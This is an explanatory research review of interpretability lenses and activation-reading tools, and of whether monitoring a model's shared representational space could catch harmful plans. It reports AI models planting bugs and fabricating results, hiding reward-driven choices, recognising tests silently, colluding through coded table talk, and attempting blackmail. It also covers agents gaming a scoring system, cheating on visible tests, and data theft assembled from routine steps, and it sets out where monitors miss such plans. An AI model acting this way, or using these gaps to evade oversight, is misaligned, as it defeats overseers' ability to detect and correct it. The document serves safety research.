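A model can also represent something it doesn't state and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't act on. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than in the base model. The "BUT" signal was also much weaker when they committed the model to the option it preferred, to a factual error, or to a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described.

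In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had rejected. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it said it had no preferences. When the researchers made it state a factual error or the unsuitable choice, it argued for that statement only 3% of the time, and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

The objection is absent from the text, but there is little sign that it affects the model's behaviour. It might explain why the model sometimes stopped, and removing "BUT" would show whether it does. Without that test, an auditor can say that the model registered a conflict, but not that the conflict influenced its argument.

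An experiment on honesty comes closer to passing both tests. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection if someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without asking for a reflection. The model had to summarise an agent's progress in 27 long transcripts where the agent had failed to find a bug and planted one. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

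Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the lens before the model began its summary. Ablating 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, undoing most of the improvement. The same ablation left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so it doesn't simply make a model less honest. Nanda's objection still partly applies, because a model that has learned to confess may depend on these words more than one that has not. A second test was less clear because removing such words raised both models' deception scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 for the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 for the untrained one.

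### Reasoning over dots

Some models can calculate while processing text that contains no reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, added strings of dots, numbers or letters between a question and the place for its answer. This filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Another model, Kimi K2.5, often produced the filler itself when asked to and then did better on the equations.

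The intermediate values are unstated, since a monitor sees only a row of dots. To test whether the model uses what it stores at these filler positions, Brauer and colleagues took the keys and values that attention heads read there in one problem and copied them into a second problem. In sums with one fact to look up, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the equations, the copying changed the model's answer 35% of the time but produced the first problem's answer only 6% of the time.

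In sums with two facts, the researchers could read one of the facts mainly at 12 of the filler positions. Copying only those positions had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect. The model therefore probably uses the values the researchers could read, and not just something else stored in the filler.

Their method for reading the values needs no labelled examples:

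1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position, in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all the problems, which removes words that are always there.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Ask another language model what numbers or concepts the list suggests.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Reading Between the Dots* reports that this method recovers 80% to 95% of the intermediate values on three kinds of task. The full paper, which adds the equations, reports 82% to 94%. These figures use the better of two judges and count only problems that the model answered correctly. The judge didn't see the problem or the answer, and had to place the right values among its top two guesses.

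Without a judge, the values were among the top two decoded tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. A judge helped most for DeepSeek V3 on sums with two facts, raising the figure from 35% to 82%. Some of this gain must come from the judge's own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced both correct numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named the correct ones in 39% of cases, presumably by recognising elements and supplying their atomic numbers itself. The element names are still real evidence from the activations. The judge could not help in this way with the equations, because their numbers are arbitrary, and the key value was readable 82% of the time with or without a judge.

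This example passes both tests more clearly than the earlier ones, and the Jacobian lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. But Brauer and colleagues chose problems that had short, nameable intermediates and gave the models no reason to hide them. An intention to deceive might not correspond to any single token.

### Tools that describe activations in sentences

Several newer tools use a language model to describe an activation in sentences, which can express relations that a list of words leaves out. These tools differ from the oracle lens described earlier, which turns its phrases into lens-like directions.

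In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, the other model plays a game in which it must hint at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle, given only activations, identifies the game and the word. They trained the oracle on conversations about activations, classification tasks and predicting nearby text.

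That exercise creates a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The oracle may reconstruct the passage from the activation and answer by reading it, as any language model could. Its answer can then be correct without revealing anything about what the first model had concluded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer *V*, turns an activation into a few paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor *R*, has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average error

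‖**h** − *R*(*V*(**h**))‖²

where **h** is the activation. The finished versions account for 60% to 80% of the variance, far more than the J-space part does, so they can in principle describe things that the lens leaves out.

The training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Some are false, such as a description of a passage about Korean historical records that named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks compare the description with the text. An auditor wants claims about what the model believes, which nobody can check that way.

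Intervening on an activation can provide some evidence that the model uses the information in its description. At the end of the first line of the "grab it" couplet, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and altered the rhyme to match. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the poem's ending, usually to "mouse" or "house".

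In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, and steering with the difference at a single token, made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't name a particular number, so its effect is harder to explain as a push towards certain words. The tool therefore helped show that the reward affected the model's answer without being stated.

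Such tools can also read information outside the J-space. Viswanath split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder and injected each into Llama-70B. The model could name the concept from the J-space part but denied noticing the remainder, even though the remainder made it far more likely to output the concept's word. An autoencoder named the concept from the remainder almost every time and gave no false positives in four control conditions. This is encouraging, but an injected concept is probably much easier to describe than one that arises naturally.

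| Tool | What it can express | Cost | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | Low: one matrix per layer, from a few dozen texts | A human or model reads a story into the list |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features from a large learned set | High: training the set and labelling each feature | Missing concepts and misleading labels |
| Activation oracle | Answers to chosen questions | High: fine-tuning a copy of the model on many tasks | Answering from reconstructed text, or inventing an answer |
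| Natural-language autoencoder | Several paragraphs | Very high: reinforcement learning on two copies | Inventing details |

Nanda built a small version of the lens for an open model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three of these tools by giving each to the same automated auditor, a copy of Opus 4.6. The auditor judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts, and another model scored its answers out of ten for correctness and evidence. The auditor did modestly better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the lens as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts.

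It did much worse on the other two transcripts. On the one about rewarded even numbers, it scored 4.5, against 10.0 with the natural-language autoencoder. One of the three claims was about whether the model registered that its answer met a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", but the auditor found the evidence inconclusive. On the transcript in which the model answered an English message in Russian, it scored 6.0, against 9.9 with the autoencoder. One claim was that the model took the user to be Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed no sign of this that early.

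The comparison favours the natural-language autoencoder, since the correct answers came from earlier work with that tool. But the lens probably missed something real in the Russian case, which has independent support. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and they later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original foreign language.

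### False alarms

We don't have a general false-alarm rate for lens readouts, because researchers rarely know what a model has concluded. The best figures are for whether models recognize that they are being tested. Gurnee and colleagues scored this with the lens by comparing the average log-probability it gives "fictional" and "simulation" with its average for 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary use lowered the average score on all eleven sets they tried, so the score seems to track something relevant.

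They then compared the lens score with natural-language autoencoders at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing recognition of a test that the model didn't mention. The lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. But flagged positions are so rare that a threshold that caught two-thirds of them would give about 130 correct alarms and nearly 14,000 false ones, if both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width. "Correct" here means only that the autoencoders also flagged the position. Nanda isn't fully convinced that the autoencoders detect recognition of tests, and points out that both methods depend on the model's word representations, so they may share errors.

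On this score, six of the sixteen evaluations averaged no higher than normal conversations on Claude.ai. The word "fictional" is probably one source of false alarms, because it often appears in the lens when the model plays a character and might also appear in a conversation about novels. Gurnee and colleagues suggest having a language model filter out such cases.

Natural-language autoencoders have done slightly better on real traffic. They flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But with so few sessions, the true flagging rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

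White-box methods also appear to miss some cases. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used internal activations to look for unstated recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that the activations indicated the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Activations alone showed recognition in 6.5% of turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The activation method therefore missed most of the turns in which the model openly recognised a test and the internal reading was clear.

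Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to use the lens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words about falsehood appear in the readout while a model repeats a false statement. In a model that had no reason to accept the statement, the count was well above the baseline, but in a model trained to trust such prompts, it was no higher than for a true statement. Such comparisons help show what a normal readout looks like. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats lens readouts more cautiously, as descriptions that don't show whether the model uses the information.

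Donnelly and colleagues measured accuracy most directly. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam questions and 14.8% of answers to ordinary user requests. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset where they tried this.

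They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten probes, 22 lens readouts and activation oracles, all built on the original model. Across four datasets, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, the best lens readout 0.717 and the best oracle 0.632. These figures overstate performance because each is the best of many versions. In one dataset, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign almost perfectly, so success there means little. On another, designed to make the model recognize tests, none of the three methods did clearly better than chance.

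These results come from one retrained model, whose sign responds mostly to exam-like questions and hardly at all to suspicions about a user's motives. A lens fitted to the original model may also misread the retrained one. But exam questions are among the easiest evaluations to recognise, and no method reliably detected when the model had recognised them.

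## Would a harmful plan have to be broadcast?

A monitor could miss most of what a model represents and still be dependable, provided that every dangerous plan had to pass through the part it can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states this idea as a conditional. If a model's strategic deliberation passes through the J-space, then someone who inspects the J-space where the model makes its decisions will see it. Relying on such a monitor takes four premises:

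1. A model needs flexible reasoning to carry out a harmful plan in an unfamiliar situation.
2. Flexible reasoning passes through the shared format.
3. An overseer can read the contents of the shared format as words.
4. A monitor can use those words to flag the plan before it does harm.

The argument resembles the one for monitoring chains of thought, with the shared format in place of written text. The chain-of-thought argument starts from the fact that a standard transformer can't carry information from its top layer back to the bottom without writing a token. Nothing in the architecture similarly forces information into the shared format. Models presumably use it because training made it useful, so each premise needs experimental evidence. The monitor also catches a plan only if all the premises are true of that plan. If each of the four premises held for 90% of the plans that satisfied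 the ones before it, the monitor would catch about 66% of plans.

### Habits and routine steps

A circuit built for one purpose is little help in a situation that training never included. To exploit such a situation, a model has to notice an opportunity, connect it to a goal and choose steps that fit the circumstances. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on a hacking evaluation within four hours and then spent days on coordinated attempts to fool its scoring system, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A single-purpose circuit seems unlikely to produce that behavior.

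Gurnee and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. They found that some well-practised computations bypass the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might do the same if training reinforced it enough. For example, developers might repeatedly reward a coding model for passing tests it can see. At first, the model may have to work out that it could return the expected values instead of solving the problem. After thousands of rewards, seeing a test file might be enough to make it return those values, and it might never represent this as cheating.

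Some evidence suggests that rewarded behaviours can disappear from a model's written reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards that favoured something other than what the task asked for. On a task with a word limit, the models wrote up to three times the limit while reasoning mostly about staying within it. On coding tasks, some chains of thought shrank to short phrases that contained nothing the monitor could use. The monitor still caught the cheating when the model drafted its solution in its reasoning. A stronger monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) similarly treats written reasoning as a temporary phase of learning, which shrinks as a model becomes competent.

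These results concern text, so they don't show where the computation went. It may have moved into the shared format, where an overseer could still find it, or into a dedicated circuit. A preference for long answers may never have involved a plan.

The limited evidence from inside models points slightly the other way. After the model described earlier was rewarded for cheating on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "trick" became more common in the lens. One might expect them to fade if the cheating had become automatic. But nobody removed those words to see whether the cheating depended on them, and a label can stay in the readout when the behaviour no longer depends on it, as "Spanish" did.

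Jayabahu compared models that learned through reward to deceive a rival with models instructed to do so. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for the truth got every comparison backwards in the rewarded model and nearly every one right in the instructed model. However, the instructed model also deceived less reliably. In other model families, the difference at the answer disappeared between pairs that deceived equally well. While Llama was learning from reward, the probe on its final layer failed only as deception became almost constant, and the truth stayed readable in the middle layers.

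So heavy reward did not make this deception look different from deception on request. This is weak evidence about whether the deception had become automatic, because the model had to keep the true bit to state its opposite. A probe could also read that bit whether or not it was in the shared format.

A harmful plan can also consist of routine steps. For example, an agent could steal data by copying a database, compressing the file and uploading it, all of which agents do every day. Combining these steps into a theft takes a decision, but a user, another agent or an earlier session that left a to-do list could have made it. The agent carrying out the steps doesn't need to represent theft, because none of the steps depends on that representation.

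### Short tasks with clear answers

The evidence that flexible reasoning passes through the shared format comes mostly from the swaps and ablations described earlier, which used questions with answers of one or two words. The researchers chose tasks where the difference between flexible and automatic computation seemed clear, but it is rarely clear in long agentic tasks. During these tasks, the model can also store intermediate results as text, so any one forward pass may need to do only a little reasoning.

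Gurnee and colleagues have shown that the model's task affects which representations enter the J-space, but they don't know what mechanism causes a representation to enter. We therefore can't rule out that a model could form a plan and keep it out of the J-space.

One of their experiments suggests that models are currently bad at keeping a concept out of the readout on request. The researchers asked a finished Claude model to copy a sentence without thinking about some concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested 40 concepts, and in nearly every trial the forbidden one appeared among the lens's top five words at some point in the sentence. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" appeared in 82%, although the model copied every sentence perfectly. Softer instructions to ignore a concept worked better, but the concept still appeared in the readout more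 than when it wasn't mentioned at all.

This test is hard for the model because naming a concept tends to bring it to mind. A model would not have that problem with a plan it formed by itself. Training might also give a model more control than an instruction does.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tested the premise on behaviour closer to real harm. They ran groups of agents, all copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters. In one scenario, two agents cheated at cards. One used innocent-sounding table talk to signal whether the count was negative, neutral or hot, and the other decoded the signal to bet. The researchers swapped the lens directions for "Negative" and "HOT" in the second agent at every position except the last, at slightly more than full strength. The share of negative hands it decoded as hot rose from 2%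 to 57%, while swapping the directions for random pairs of words left it at 2%.

The edit may have pushed the model towards the word "hot" without exchanging the two counts, because a true exchange should also have turned hot hands negative, and this never happened. "Negative" and "hot" were also the possible answers, so the experiment is closer to a test of report than to the swap of "spider" for "ant". It also tested only the decoding of a signal, which is much simpler than deciding to collude.

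### Training what a model would say if asked

*Counterfactual reflection training*, the method behind the honesty experiment described earlier, tests a prediction of the whole account. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say if asked should change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

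1. They took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start each task and cut it off at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a reflection of two to four paragraphs, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in view. (The constitution sets out how Claude should behave.)
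4. They removed the principles from the text and trained the model on the reflection alone.

The training never showed the model a better way to finish a task. In the tests, nobody asked it to reflect, and it didn't write reflections.

In the first test, which used the planted bugs, the trained model scored better mostly because it began to admit the fabrication outright. In each of the second test's 100 role-plays, the system prompt gave the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive. For example, a launch-safety reviewer had to play down anomalies. The trained model usually refused and told the user about the instruction.

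The table gives both models' average scores, where lower is more honest, with and without ablation of the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection (63 of them in the second test):

| Test | Untrained score | Trained score | Benefit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, no ablation | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Planted bugs, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Role-plays, no ablation | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
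| Role-plays, with ablation | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The ablation removed about five-sixths of the benefit in the first test but only about a quarter in the second. So in the second test, most of what the model had learned worked through something other than the ablated directions. The researchers suggest it worked through J-space contents missing from their word list, or through changes the lens doesn't capture.

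The first test is good evidence that a model can use concepts from the lens to guide its behaviour without writing them down. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda likes the technique but thinks it gives little support to the paper's main claims, because several other theories about how models think could have inspired it. This criticism seems right for the improvement in honesty, since training a model to talk about honesty might make it more honest through almost any mechanism. The ablation result is more specific evidence, at least in the first test.

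It is also unclear how far the result extends to harmful plans. The training used words to teach the model about honesty, so it is not surprising that the lesson depended on directions for words. A model that learned to deceive because deception earned a higher reward would not have been taught to do so in words.

### Plans without a short name

Even if a plan is in the shared format, it may go unnoticed because the lens shows only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a lone fragment such as "photo" could belong to many different words.

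Harmful plans may often lack a short name. Suppose a model intends to leave a flaw in code, and the flaw will matter only when a company uses that code to train its next model. The readout might contain "training", "later" and "bug", all of which are normal in a coding session. The Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" in Qwen's readouts suggest that models represent abstract states for which English has no single token.

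The lens averages over ordinary text, which could also hide an unusual plan. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens favours directions with consistent effects, so a concept that matters a great deal in one rare situation but does something different elsewhere could be almost invisible.

The argument relies on unfamiliar situations to make a model reason flexibly, but the lens works best on familiar concepts. A new plan may still combine familiar concepts. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "threat" gave a reader a fair idea of what the model could do in that situation.

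Gurnee and colleagues report that readouts at some positions and layers make no sense, and they can't tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. Tools that write sentences can express more, but they sometimes invent details.

### In time, but ambiguous

Timing is the more encouraging part of the last premise. In the blackmail scenario, the relevant words appeared in the readout before the model wrote anything. When Opus 4.6 was about to plant a bug, "fake" appeared in the readout at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word suggesting deception. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it as the model writes and delay an action until the check finishes.

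Deciding what the words mean is much harder. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was fabricating a result, and also when Opus 4.5 noticed that someone had given it forged search results. In the blackmail scenario, it seems to have meant that the model suspected a test. An alarm triggered by "fake" would therefore flag models that notice deception as well as models that are deceiving someone.

More alarming words can mislead too. By the end of the blackmail prompt, the readout included "threatening", "assassination" and "murder", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. The words may have described an option the model considered and rejected, or only its interpretation of the emails.

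Molinari and Bettineschi measured how often such words appear in honest agents' readouts. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the readout, as did 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. If 100 of 10,000 agents were colluding, these rates would give 86 correct alarms and 3,267 false ones. Words for remorse alone, such as "apologize" and "regret", did better. They appeared in 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones, which would give 51 correct alarms and 297 false ones. The researchers picked the words from the colluding agents' own readouts, so the lists would probably do worse on new cases.

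Comparing agents with one another helped detect collusion. In 35 of 50 runs with collusion, the two colluding agents shared one of these words that neither honest agent had. In the honest runs, a pair of agents shared such a word that the others lacked in 4 of 50. But a more general detector, which looked for any concept that two agents shared more with each other than with the rest, fell to chance when the agents had different roles.

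Probes have the same problem with false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%. Training against a monitor's signal can also make the signal less reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mention evaluations less, but it kept responding to them.

### How far the evidence goes

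Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that a sophisticated plan would have to appear there. Their reasons include behaviour that has become automatic and concepts without a single-token name. They recommend using the lens, which takes little compute, alongside other methods to pick out transcripts for review.

Nanda sees the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses about why a model did something. Nanda doesn't expect it to flag everything important and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though almost no existing interpretability technique is that reliable. If the lens suggested that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, Nanda would become moderately more confident that it had. Nanda also wants ways to read a model's working memory as a backup for chain-of-thought monitoring, because larger models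 may be able to fit their most worrying reasoning into a single forward pass.

The argument works best for a model that comes across an opportunity its training didn't prepare it for, has to work out silently how to use it, and thinks about it in common words. The blackmail scenario fits this description well. The argument also partly covers plans that take many forward passes, because the model has to write down some of its reasoning, and a monitor can read that text alongside the activations. The text no longer helps if a model can reason at length in vectors, which might also drift away from the directions for words.

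The argument does not cover harmful habits learned through reward, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the visible tests. It also doesn't cover an agent that carries out one harmless-looking part of someone else's plan. It may not cover sabotage that depends on an idea without a short name.

Some harm involves no plan. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, asks whether AI systems will fail by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread a file name has no harmful intention for a monitor to find. The readout might contain a word such as "delete" before the agent acts, but the same word would appear if the agent were about to delete the right database.
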